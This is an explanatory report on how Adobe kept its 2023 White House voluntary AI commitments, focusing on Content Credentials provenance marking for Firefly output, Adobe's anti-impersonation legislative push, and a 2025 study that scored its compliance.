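# Adobe and the White House Voluntary AI Commitments, from September 2023 to 2026

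## What Adobe signed in September 2023 and what it said about it

Adobe is the American software company behind Photoshop, Illustrator and the PDF format. Since March 2023 it has also offered Firefly, a family of generative AI models, the first of which produced images from written descriptions. On 12 September 2023 Adobe joined the voluntary AI commitments that President Biden's administration had negotiated with the industry. The White House announced seven other new signatories that day: Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*, by the Fortune columnist Meyer (2023), lists the seven companies that had signed in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

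The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which Adobe signed, sets no deadlines, contains no penalties for breaking the commitments, and gives nobody the job of checking compliance. The closest it comes to oversight is the companies' promise to publish reports on their own models. The administration, which was drafting an executive order on AI at the time, presented the pledge as a "bridge to government action". A Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail called it a stopgap, because Congress had discussed AI legislation but passed nothing significant.

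The eight commitments, in the order of the text, are:

1. Test models by deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm (red-teaming), using both staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, against hackers and insiders.
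4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Give users a way to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short and where people should not use them.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Much of this list fits the developers of large general-purpose models better than it fits Adobe. Under the first commitment, for example, companies agree to look at whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could copy itself. The fifth commitment is closest to Adobe's business, and Adobe had been working since 2019 on the problem it addresses.

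### How a picture can carry a record of its origin

The fifth commitment names two techniques, provenance and watermarking, which Adobe later combined with a third, fingerprinting. To see how all three work, suppose someone types "a lighthouse in a storm" into Firefly and downloads the image.

Provenance metadata is information about where a picture came from, stored with the file. For the lighthouse, it would include the fact that AI made the picture and the name of the model. Adobe's software then signs this record cryptographically, using a secret key to compute a code from both the record and the picture. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered either one since the signing. These signed records are called Content Credentials. They can be lost because they are stored with the file and aren't part of the visible picture. A screenshot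 of the lighthouse is a new file without the record, and a social media platform may discard the record when a user uploads the original.

An invisible watermark is a pattern in an image's pixels that software can read but people can't see. A screenshot copies the pixels, so the watermark can survive even when the metadata is lost. It can point to a full record kept elsewhere, so it doesn't have to contain all the information itself.

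A fingerprint is a compact code that software computes from a picture's appearance, without changing the picture, and stores in a database with the provenance record. When a stray copy turns up, the software computes the code again and searches for a match. This works only if someone has already stored the record. Adobe (2024) named the combination of signed metadata, watermark and fingerprint Durable Content Credentials. The watermark and fingerprint are used to recover missing metadata.

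The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe helped found, writes the open technical standard that Content Credentials follow. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded in 2019 and leads, promotes the standard and offers free software for it. Adobe's general counsel told a Senate subcommittee that the initiative had 1,500 members by July 2023 (Rao, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dana Rao*).

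### The fifth commitment, clause by clause

Companies agree to develop and deploy mechanisms that let users recognize AI-generated audio and visual content, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". The "or" matters for Adobe because a company that attaches signed metadata without changing the pixels has still chosen one of the listed options. The commitment does not cover AI-written text.

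The text does not define "robust." Signed metadata could be considered robust because nobody can forge or alter it unnoticed, but a mark that disappears in a screenshot is arguably not robust in any useful sense. Adobe acknowledged in *How Adobe designed its Firefly generative AI model with transparency and disclosure* (March 2024), a case study it wrote for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that malicious parties can remove even cryptographically verifiable metadata. The stricter reading seems closer to the stated purpose, since a person who sees an image without its record learns nothing about where it came from. But the drafters offered provenance as sufficient by itself, which supports the more lenient reading.

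The duty is also loosely worded about timing. It covers systems that a company introduces "after the watermarking system is developed", which makes little sense for a company that chooses provenance and has no watermarking system. The drafters presumably meant whichever mechanism the company picked. This hardly matters for Adobe, because Content Credentials are older than Firefly.

The companies also promise tools or APIs (interfaces that other programs can query) to determine whether a piece of content came from their own system, which is a much narrower task than detecting AI content in general. Adobe already had something similar in Verify, a free website where anyone can inspect a file's Content Credentials. Parsons (2023), who runs the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe, told senators in *Written Statement of Andy Parsons* that Verify could also recover a lost record by matching,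 if the record was in cloud storage. He rejected detection from the pixels alone as too prone to error. An empty result on Verify is therefore inconclusive, because the picture may be a photograph or a Firefly image whose record is gone and has no match.

Under the commitments, the watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. By Adobe's account in the Partnership on AI case study, its credential also gave the model's version.

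The exemption is wide. The commitment doesn't cover content that people can readily distinguish from reality, or content designed to be recognizable as the work of a company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice. It therefore covers a photorealistic lighthouse but probably not a cartoon one. The exemption could have applied to much of what Adobe's customers make, such as posters, illustrations and decorative lettering. Adobe didn't rely on it. When Firefly went on commercial release on 13 September, Adobe (2023) stated that every asset would carry Content Credentials by default.

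Finally, the companies pledge to work with industry peers and standards bodies "as appropriate" on a technical framework for telling AI content from human content. Adobe could point to C2PA and did not need to start anything new.

### Which models the pledge covered, and for how long

The fifth commitment has the same wording in the White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, as in the September text. The sentence on scope above it, which determines which models the commitment covers, is different.

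In July, the model-specific commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for image generation. In September, the standard of comparison became the signatory's own most advanced model.

The September wording covered only models more powerful than the company's own existing ones, so the pledge did not apply to the first Firefly model, which had been in public testing since March. Strictly speaking, Adobe's promise to the White House did not require it to mark images from that model, though it did so anyway. A later, more powerful Firefly model would be covered as soon as Adobe released it, regardless of how it compared with OpenAI's or Google's products.

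Whether the July wording would have been easier on Adobe depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the threshold for images was roughly DALL-E 2, and a later Firefly model could have exceeded it and been covered. If the frontier moves with the market, a company that stays one step behind the leaders could sign the pledge and never have any obligations under it. The September wording prevents this, which is probably why the wording changed, since most of the new signatories were not competing to build the most powerful model.

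Neither the July nor the September version explains how to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. The July version had a separate comparison for image generators, which the September version dropped. If Adobe followed an image model with its first model for video or sound, the wording wouldn't settle whether the new model was more powerful overall. A sensible reader would probably consider a first video model new enough to be in scope. Cheaper, faster versions of an existing model are a clearer case and would mostly be out of scope.

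The September text is softer in a few other places. It adds that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, and the list of dangers to test for now applies "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That concession is reasonable for Adobe, because the list includes self-replication, which few people worry about in image generators.

Both versions include the same clause on duration. The companies state that they intend to keep to the pledge until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" take effect. The clause sets no end date and does not depend on who is president. It does not specify which country's regulations count, or whether the eight commitments lapse together or one at a time. One at a time is the more natural reading, because a law on marking images does not protect model weights. These questions had no practical importance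 until 2026, when laws began to require the marking of AI content.

### What Adobe said about the pledge

Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* described the commitments as not legally binding. Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel and chief trust officer, told Axios that the company had already spent four years on responsible AI, including its leadership of the Content Authenticity Initiative. He said he was "really excited to see the White House step in" and added, "We need that momentum from the White House to really push these initiatives".

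Those remarks are about marking, but most of what Adobe published around the announcement was about the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right (FAIR) Act, a law it wanted Congress to pass so that artists could sue people who use AI to imitate them for profit. The proposal is the subject of the headline and summary of Adobe's 12 September blog post, *The FAIR Act* (2023). Rao used the White House commitments partly as a contrast to it. The Fashion Law, a legal news site, reported that he pointed out their lack of protection for creators' styles. Axios also reported that Adobe was urging the other signatories to support the FAIR Act.

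A week later the trade group BSA, on whose board Rao sat, published *Why AI?*, an article under his name. It has two sentences on the commitments, calling them a "strong foundation" and an important step in the collaboration between industry and government. It then describes the licensed and public-domain images on which Adobe had trained Firefly, and devotes a six-sentence paragraph to the FAIR Act. It does not mention Content Credentials or watermarking.

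This balance is understandable because Adobe already marked AI-generated content and had little to announce on the fifth commitment, while it still wanted the FAIR Act. In its March launch release for Firefly, Adobe (2023) had promised that AI-generated content would be "tagged accordingly". Rao (2023) stated in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, his written answers after his Senate appearance in July, that Firefly attached Content Credentials automatically.

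News coverage of the commitments could give the slightly mistaken impression that Adobe had pledged to watermark Firefly's images. Rao made no such promise in his remarks to Axios or his BSA article, and the release of 13 September mentions only Content Credentials. The White House summarized the fifth commitment as a mechanism "such as a watermarking system", although the full text gave provenance equal standing. The Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail listed watermarking AI-generated content among the steps that the commitments "require". Axios was more careful, referring to "watermarking or other technology".

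It can't have helped that Firefly's test version put a visible watermark on its images. The watermark was meant to remind users that they could not yet use the images commercially, as Creativity Squared noted in its write-up of an interview with Parsons, and Adobe planned to remove it after the test period. It had little to do with the hidden watermarks under debate.

In November 2023, Parsons described invisible watermarking as a feature that the C2PA standard supported, but did not commit Firefly to it. By March 2024, Adobe was promising a durable hidden watermark for "the next iteration of Firefly image generation" in the Partnership on AI case study. The same document cites the White House commitments among the policy efforts Adobe had joined, but does not present the watermark as a requirement of those commitments.

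### From the FAIR Act to the CREATOR Act

Adobe had first proposed its anti-impersonation law in July 2023, when Axios (2023) reported the idea ahead of Rao's Senate testimony. Rao argued that copyright protects particular works but not a style. That had mattered little when close imitation took skill and time, but with generative AI a few words of prompting are enough. He wanted artists to be able to claim statutory damages, which are set by law, so that they would not have to prove their losses from an imitation. Meyer observed that the proposal would also suit Adobe and its peers, because it targeted the impersonator rather than the company that sold the tool.

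No FAIR Act followed in that form. In December 2024, Adobe's *An artist’s style is precious* (2024) welcomed a House bill on digital replicas, the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act, and in July 2025 Adobe's *How smart public policy can supercharge AI innovation and fuel growth* (2025) called for its passage. That bill concerned voices and likenesses, but Adobe's complaint had been mainly about style. A bill on style, the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026), followed on 2 June 2026. Adobe championed it, according to Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*.

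The CREATOR Act would give visual artists a federal right against "stylistic impersonation". The term covers still images made with AI to deliberately imitate an artist's recognizable traits, if the images are likely to mislead viewers or affect the market for the artist's work. Statutory damages would run from $10,000 to $150,000 per work. The provider of a general-purpose AI system would be liable only if it both configured the system to imitate a specific artist and advertised that ability, so the feature Meyer noticed in 2023 is still there. The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn’t Protect Creators From AI Theft* pointed out that the bill would not stop companies from training AI on artists' work without consent. The bill also would not require AI content to be marked, so it would not replace the fifth commitment if it passed. It went to the House Judiciary Committee, which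 had not scheduled it for consideration when Net Influencer reported on it that June.

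## How Adobe marked AI-generated content from 2023 to 2025

Adobe was already attaching Content Credentials automatically when it signed the commitments. According to the Partnership on AI case study, since 2022 it had added them to every image downloaded from Adobe Stock, its library of licensed pictures, to show that the image came from there. It had also added them to images from the test version of Firefly. The design news site Creative Bloq reported that users made two billion images with that version.

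Adobe brought the marking to more products when it released Firefly commercially on 13 September 2023, the day after the White House announcement. Firefly features left testing in Photoshop, Illustrator and Adobe Express. The Photoshop features were Generative Fill, which adds or replaces part of a picture, and Generative Expand, which continues a picture beyond its edges. White, an Adobe employee, told users in *Adobe Releases Firefly and Photoshop Generative Fill Out of Beta* that both tools would turn on Content Credentials automatically. White said many users had shown interest in this and did not mention the White House. Adobe must have planned a release of that size well before September, so the pledge probably did not change how it marked content that week.

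### From prompt to inspection

Suppose again that someone types "a lighthouse in a storm" into the Firefly website and downloads the result. Adobe knows the picture is AI-generated without having to detect it, because its own system made it. Adobe notifies the user that the download will carry Content Credentials. The user can't decline them on the Firefly website.

Adobe's software then writes the record, which, according to Adobe's Firefly help page, lists the issuer (Adobe Inc.), the date of issue, the app or device, the AI tool, and the actions taken. For Firefly output, the actions entry reads only "Created" or "Other edits". Images from the website's text-to-image feature also get a thumbnail. The record doesn't include the user's name or the prompt. According to an October 2024 version of the page, the automatic record also left out previews of any other files used in the picture and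 links to those files' existing credentials, so a reader could learn that someone had used Firefly but not what they had started from.

Next, the software signs the record. A valid signature proves that Adobe issued the record and that nobody has since changed it or the picture. It doesn't prove that the record is complete or correct, because a record with an honest mistake in it would get an equally valid signature. Adobe's 2025 help page *Use Content Credentials* advised people to trust a credential as much as they trust the app that recorded it. That is a reasonable standard for the lighthouse, because Adobe both made the picture and signed the record.

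The signed record goes into the downloaded file, and Adobe "may" also store a copy in its public Content Credentials cloud. An older Adobe help text, *Content Credentials*, says that a record in the file is more private but makes the file larger and is easy to lose, while a record in the cloud is public and recoverable. Without a cloud copy, a record lost from the file cannot be recovered.

Someone who finds the lighthouse picture can upload it to Verify, or to Inspect, the similar tool in Adobe's later Content Authenticity app. If the record is still in the file, the tool checks the signature against that exact file. If the record is missing, the tool can search the cloud for similar-looking pictures and show them as possible matches. A possible match is weaker evidence than an intact signature, because the person has to judge whether the two pictures are the same.

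### Which output Adobe marked by default

In its early help text, Adobe promised credentials on "all content generated with Adobe Firefly", with other apps to follow. It added them to Photoshop with the September 2023 release. In *Content Credentials*, a post on Adobe's user forum, sjhoyes (2024) asked whether Generative Fill turned them on. Another user quoted Adobe's Photoshop help, which stated that Photoshop would "automatically append" credentials to pictures made with Generative Fill or Generative Expand when users exported them as PNG or JPG files.

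Tests in June 2024 confirmed this for Generative Fill but not for Generative Remove, a Firefly tool in Lightroom and Camera Raw. For PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024), a photographer used Generative Fill to remove a speck of dust from a film photograph and uploaded it to Instagram, which labeled it "Made with AI". The metadata of a file edited with Generative Fill contained a C2PA signature and named Firefly. A picture edited with Generative Remove had no C2PA data and got no label. Adobe replied that Generative Remove was still in early access and that Lightroom would attach credentials automatically once the tool became generally available. That October, in a release on new Firefly models, Adobe (2024) said the credentials applied to "select Firefly-powered features" across its apps.

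Adobe then narrowed its stated policy. On 23 October 2024, it still promised on its Firefly help page to add credentials automatically to the output of Firefly features "such as Generative fill and Text to Vector Graphic". By 23 September 2025, the date on a Chinese-language version of the same page, *Content Credentials 概觀*, Adobe promised this only for assets in which Firefly had generated 100% of the pixels. *Use Content Credentials* is consistent with the narrower rule, describing credentials as generally optional except for content from the Firefly website or APIs and other content generated completely by AI. Adobe's *Report March 2026* (2026), which it submitted under the European code on disinformation, likewise refers to content "wholly generated" with Firefly.

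It is less clear when Photoshop itself changed, or how consistently. In *Will Content Credentials ever be optional?*, LiquidFractal (2026) complained that Photoshop had marked a piece of digital art as Firefly's work although the artist refused to use Firefly. Another user in the same thread, ThioJoe, exported a Generative Fill picture with credentials switched off and found none in the file. A month later, ThioJoe encountered a forced credential, which stayed even after they deleted every layer and added a blank white one. These are forum anecdotes, but they suggest that by early 2026 Photoshop users could not easily predict whether an edited picture would carry a mark.

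Parsons had already made an argument that could support the narrower rule. He told PetaPixel in 2024 that millions of people use AI for the same cosmetic improvements they used to make without it. He thought platforms should label an image as AI-made only if it was wholly AI-generated. In his November 2023 statement to senators, he gave the example of a candidate who uses AI to remove background distractions from a photo of her shaking hands with voters. The photo is still authentic in the sense that matters, because she did shake their hands.

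This is a good argument about labels but a poor one for leaving out the record. Parsons also told PetaPixel that when AI has only edited an image, viewers should be able to see "the full context of Content Credentials", which is impossible if none are attached. The 100% rule also leaves out some of the pictures most likely to deceive. PetaPixel's photographer used Generative Fill to replace a dog with a kitten in a real photograph, and the same tool could add a weapon or remove a witness. People would believe such a picture because most of its pixels are real. The fifth commitment refers to AI-generated content without saying how much of a picture AI must have made, so Adobe could argue that its narrower default complied. Adobe dropped the limit in August 2026, when it began automatically attaching credentials to qualifying content that people create or edit with generative AI.

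### Video, sound and other companies' models

Adobe extended the marking in the Firefly app as it added new media. On 24 April 2025, it made its Firefly Video Model generally available and opened the app to models from Google and OpenAI (Adobe, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that all AI-generated content would carry Content Credentials showing whether it came from a Firefly model or a partner's. An Adobe spokesperson said the same about the Firefly app in Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'*.

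Adobe kept this policy as it offered more models. In July 2025 it added models from Pika, Luma AI and Topaz Labs, and NewscastStudio's *Adobe adds new AI video tools and partner models to Firefly* (2025) reported that the credentials disclosed which model had made each asset. By then people had generated more than 26 billion assets with Adobe's own Firefly models. The same round of updates added AI-generated sound and Google's Veo 3 video model, according to Digital Camera World's *Say what?!?*, which also reported that AI-generated content in Firefly received credentials automatically. That general description covers sound, but Adobe's Firefly help page gave only text-to-image as an example of what it marked.

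By 5 December 2025, Adobe was also offering partner models outside the Firefly app, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image available in Photoshop's Generative Fill, Illustrator and Adobe Express. In its answers to questions about partner models, Adobe promised credentials for images "wholly created" with generative AI. Someone who used Google's model to change part of a photograph in Photoshop would therefore be no more certain of getting credentials automatically than someone who used Adobe's model.

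The 100% rule could also produce odd results for video. matthewc63168841 (2025), in *Firefly Credentials*, objected that Firefly had marked a video as "100% AI generated" although the user had supplied the starting photograph. Both descriptions are defensible, since Firefly had presumably generated every frame but the scene came from a real photograph. The basic automatic record had no place to note the photograph. Someone signing as Sam replied that they had shared the question with the product team and would post an update once the team answered.

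### Durable Content Credentials and the promised watermark

Durable Content Credentials back up the signed metadata with an invisible watermark and a fingerprint, because any one of the three can fail. Even the watermark may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. In Futurum Group's *Generative AI Spurs Adobe’s Investment In Digital Content Transparency*, Adobe researcher John Collomosse described recovering records by fingerprint as opt-in.

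Adobe first offered the full combination to people who wanted credit for their own work. On 8 October 2024, Adobe (2024) announced Adobe Content Authenticity, a free web app that lets creators sign images, audio and video in batches. They can add their name, website and social media accounts, and can ask AI companies not to train on their work. Adobe planned a public beta for the first quarter of 2025 and launched it that April. PetaPixel's *Why Photographers Should Care About the New Content Authenticity App* (2025) showed a profile with a name verified through LinkedIn. The app stores the credentials in both the file and the cloud and adds an invisible watermark, which Adobe warned might slightly affect image quality.

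Adobe probably did not add this watermark to Firefly's output by default before the end of 2025. It released Firefly Image Model 4 in April 2025, about a year after promising a watermark for the next version, but in September its Firefly help page still described only metadata and cloud storage. *Use Content Credentials* mentions the watermark only in connection with the Content Authenticity app.

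There is little outside evidence on whether Adobe watermarked Firefly images. In *Invisible watermarking in AI generated images*, a 2024 thread on Adobe's forum, a user asked whether Firefly hid a watermark in its images. A volunteer who did not work for Adobe pointed to a checking tool. The user found that the tool no longer recognized a Firefly image after another program had opened and resaved it. Digital Camera World's *If you don't tick this box in Photoshop, you're a fool* reported that turning on credentials in Photoshop or Lightroom also added the watermark, but this conflicts with Adobe's own description, which is the better guide to its products. Adobe could have watermarked Firefly images without announcing it, though that would be strange when it was advertising the same feature in another app.

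In October 2025 Adobe began selling watermarking to businesses. *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises* describes an API that lets companies sign their files and embed persistent watermarks. By the end of 2025 an artist or a large company could get all three layers from Adobe, while someone who downloaded an image from Firefly could count only on the signed metadata, with a cloud record as a possible backup.

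### What happens to the record online

A user can remove that metadata without skill or bad intent. In *Question About Content Credentials in Adobe FireFly*, Kyle_90 (2023) reported cropping a Firefly image, exporting it as a PNG, and finding that Verify no longer showed any credentials. The user worried that this broke Adobe's terms, which forbid removing them. An Adobe community manager answered that the rule was aimed at people who remove credentials deliberately, for example to mislead others, and that Adobe did not prohibit using editing programs that fail to keep them.

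The larger problem was that social media platforms can strip the metadata, as Adobe openly acknowledged. Parsons told senators in 2023 that this might happen even if a campaign had attached the metadata, and asked Congress to require that provenance stay with content wherever it goes. In *Use Content Credentials*, Adobe wrote that the loss "often occurs when publishing online", because many websites resize files and discard extra metadata.

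Two investigations in October 2025 measured the extent of this problem. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight major platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that users had to click to open. The test used only one clip, and it didn't come from Firefly. But all eight platforms failed in the same way, and they would probably treat Adobe's metadata no better than OpenAI's, since both follow the same standard.

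The news site Indicator ran a larger and slightly different test, checking whether platforms label AI content for their users. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best on images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

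A platform can read the credentials when someone uploads a file, use them to add a label, and then discard them. This may explain why, in PetaPixel's June 2024 test, Instagram labeled an image made entirely with Firefly. That result is the most direct evidence that Adobe's marking could reach ordinary viewers. But labeling depended heavily on the platform. PetaPixel could avoid the label on an image from Meta's own generator by uploading a screenshot, even though the screenshot still showed Meta's visible watermark.

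### Adobe's answer to the platforms

Adobe tried both to work around the platforms and to win their cooperation. In October 2024, it released a test version of a Chrome extension that finds and displays credentials on web pages, including credentials that the site has removed, if a recoverable record exists. The extension helps people who care enough about provenance to install it, but it does little for people using phone apps, who are probably the ones the fifth commitment was meant to protect.

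The Content Authenticity Initiative grew from 1,500 members in July 2023 to 2,000 that November, 3,700 in October 2024 and more than 5,000 a year later. C2PA also gained influential members. *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on its steering committee alongside Adobe. Adobe chairs C2PA's technical working group and co-chairs its conformance task force, which deals with whether products follow the standard. In 2025 C2PA started a program to certify products that do.

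Adoption by camera and phone makers was a more concrete success. Samsung's Galaxy S25 became the first smartphone with built-in C2PA support in February 2025, and Google's Pixel 10 followed in August with credentials on every photo it takes. Nikon added them to a camera and Sony to a camcorder. The credentials help people prove that a photograph is real, but they can still be lost when someone posts it online.

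The Post found platforms owned by Google, Meta and Microsoft, LinkedIn's parent company, removing credentials even though all three companies sat on the C2PA steering committee at the time. Parsons conceded to Indicator that "display on platforms is inconsistent" and said that many platforms read the data but sometimes used it only internally. He expected more of them to display it in the following months.

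He was partly right. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a reporter posted to the same five platforms more than 200 new images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Those four had improved since October, but Instagram had not and labeled only 15 of 105 posts.

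## How researchers scored Adobe against all eight commitments

Content marking was one of Adobe's eight commitments. In August 2025, nearly two years after Adobe signed, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first comprehensive check on whether the signatories had kept their commitments. They gave Adobe 11 points out of 30. MIT Technology Review had examined the question a year earlier, but it contacted only the seven companies that signed in July 2023.

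### How the scoring worked

The commitments don't specify what counts as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question with written criteria. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. If a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for Adobe was Firefly Image 3.

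The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A zero therefore means they did not find enough public evidence, and Adobe may have done work it never described.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so this rate is less impressive than it sounds. On average, the two scorers disagreed on about seven of the 30 questions per company, so a difference of one or two points between companies means little. Adobe, however, was five points below the average.

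### Adobe's result

| Commitment | Adobe's points | Adobe's score | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 0% | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 1 of 4 | 25% | 53% |
| 3. Model-weight security | 0 of 3 | 0% | 23% |
| 4. Third-party reporting of flaws | 1 of 2 | 50% | 34% |
| 5. Content marking | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 3 of 7 | 43% | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 1 of 4 | 25% | 55% |
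| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | 33% | 35% |
| **Total** | **11 of 30** | **36.7%** | **53.3%** |

Adobe also scored below the 44.6% average for the companies that signed with it in September 2023. It tied with Inflection and Stability AI. Only Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored lower, at 13.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%.

More than a third of Adobe's points came from content marking. Without that commitment, Adobe would have 7 of 26 points, or about 27%. The same calculation for all 16 companies gives an average of about 47%.

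Three of those seven points were also easy to get. Every company received one for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run forum on AI safety standards, and another for describing what its model could do. Every company except Apple received one for listing prohibited uses. Adobe earned the other four for adding Firefly to its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws; publishing a list of Firefly's known limitations; scanning for known child sexual abuse material; and starting a program to teach AI literacy and other digital skills to 30 million people by 2030.

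### The full marks on content marking

Adobe's four points on the fifth commitment are defensible, but some of the evidence for them is weak. The criterion for images was a system that marks the output of the company's own AI models. Wang and colleagues mainly cited the Adobe Content Authenticity web app, which is for creators' own work and did not open to the public until after the study's cut-off. They also noted that Firefly supported Content Credentials, which is the relevant evidence, but they could have made a stronger case by adding that Adobe had attached credentials to Firefly images automatically since before it signed the commitments.

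The researchers cited the same app for audio because creators can use it to sign sound files. But the model they were scoring, Firefly Image 3, makes only images. Amazon got its audio point by default because its flagship models had no audio features, and Adobe could have received the point for the same reason.

Companies could earn another point for a tool that determines whether a piece of content came from their system. Adobe received it for Verify, which can't recognize Firefly images whose records are lost. OpenAI received it for a tool that estimates how likely it is that DALL-E 3 made an image, and Amazon for one that looks for a watermark. Neither of those tools depends on metadata that a screenshot would lose. The yes-or-no scoring doesn't reflect this difference, though the commitment doesn't require the tool to work on files without metadata.

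The fourth point, for working with industry peers on a technical framework, is hard to dispute given Adobe's role in the Content Authenticity Initiative and C2PA.

Thirteen of the other 15 companies also received full marks for content marking. Eight of them, including the data-analysis software company Palantir, received 100% by default because they did not make audio or image models. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, and only Stability AI and Apple lost points. The researchers did not test how well anyone's marking worked, so Adobe lost no points for credentials that disappeared on social media or for AI editing tools that attached none.

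### Whether the low marks were fair

Wang and colleagues accepted that Adobe tested Firefly internally, but gave it no point for internal red-teaming because Adobe had not made clear which risks it tested for. Their criteria required testing for at least misuse, societal risks and national security risks. They also gave Adobe no point for external red-teaming, because they did not consider a bug bounty an organized testing exercise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the third point, which required covering every danger on the White House's list.

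Adobe had disclosed slightly more about internal red-teaming than its score of zero suggests. In a slide presentation, Adobe (2024) listed red-teaming among its ways of reducing harm and bias, and compared two unnamed image models on the ages and genders of the people they depicted. Adobe's undated article *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* describes using red-teaming to decide which language to address first, with a focus on racial slurs and the protection of children. These examples cover misuse and societal risk but not national security, so the zero is correct under the study's criteria.

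However, those criteria are stricter than the commitments Adobe signed. The researchers quoted the July 2023 version, which lacks the September version's limit to dangers relevant to the model. A more lenient scorer could have given Adobe the point for internal testing.

A company's information-sharing score depends partly on which groups it belongs to. Adobe got no credit for C2PA because the researchers did not know of any non-public information that C2PA's members shared. Unlike Adobe, Amazon and Anthropic belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and they got the equivalent point for it.

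Wang and colleagues found nothing from Adobe on how it protects model weights, and scored it zero. This commitment is relevant to Adobe because a thief with Firefly's weights could run the model without Adobe's filters or Content Credentials. But the researchers acknowledged that publishing too much about security can weaken it. Nine other companies also got zero in the detailed scores. Palantir got full marks there by default because it does not develop frontier models, although the paper's summary lists it among the companies that got zero.

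The researchers' clearest mistake was in how they scored bug bounties. The fourth commitment lets companies either set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems or add those systems to an existing bounty program. Adobe did the second. TechRepublic's *Adobe Adds Firefly and Content Credentials to Bug Bounty Program* (2024) reported rewards of $100 to $10,000. That July, Adobe (2024) opened a paid program to the public and offered an extra 10% until the end of the year for valid reports on Firefly or Content Credentials. Because the researchers made each option a separate point, a company that did what the commitment asked could get only half marks.

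Two of the points the researchers withheld under the seventh commitment are also debatable. They did not count Adobe's work on fairness as safety research, although the commitment's title includes "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". They found no evidence on privacy, but the web app announcement they cited for content marking included Adobe's statement that it never trains Firefly on customer content. The point they gave for protecting children was generous, because Adobe's scanning compares files with known abuse images and wouldn't recognize a new one made with AI.

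Adobe would have 15 out of 30 if it received the four most arguable points, for internal red-teaming, bounties, fairness research and privacy. That would still be slightly below the average, even without scoring the other companies as leniently.

The score for public reporting is harder to excuse. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, but the sixth was a promise to publish, so a missing report breaks the commitment itself. The researchers found no Adobe report on Firefly's appropriate uses, its effects on societal risks, its safety evaluations or the results of adversarial testing. A list written for chatbot companies doesn't fully explain the score, because Stability AI, which also makes image models, had published intended uses for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Child safety, which is plainly relevant to an image generator, also counted as a subject for safety evaluations.

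Adobe was not among the eight companies that Wang and colleagues named as having publicly discussed their conduct in relation to the commitments. The researchers recommended Anthropic's approach, a web page that matches each promise with the company's actions. A similar page from Adobe would have made their job easier. Salesforce, which signed on the same day as Adobe, had also published a progress report, and it scored 50%.

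### What Adobe has published since the cut-off

Adobe has made its most visible progress on bug bounties. Adobe says outside researchers tested Firefly and other products in a live hacking competition in 2025. On 11 May 2026, it introduced a reward tier for AI flaws that pays up to $15,000 for the most serious. The tier covers Firefly's image, video and custom models, and the guidance for researchers includes security attacks and "model abuse".

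Ten days later, Adobe held a contest for finding AI vulnerabilities at a security conference in Miami. Ekoparty (2026), the organizer, advertised prizes for the top three researchers. On 1 September, Adobe moved its bounty program to a new platform, Intigriti, as Adobe (2026) had announced. The top reward was still $15,000 in late November. With a dedicated AI tier and a contest, Adobe would probably now get both points for third-party reporting.

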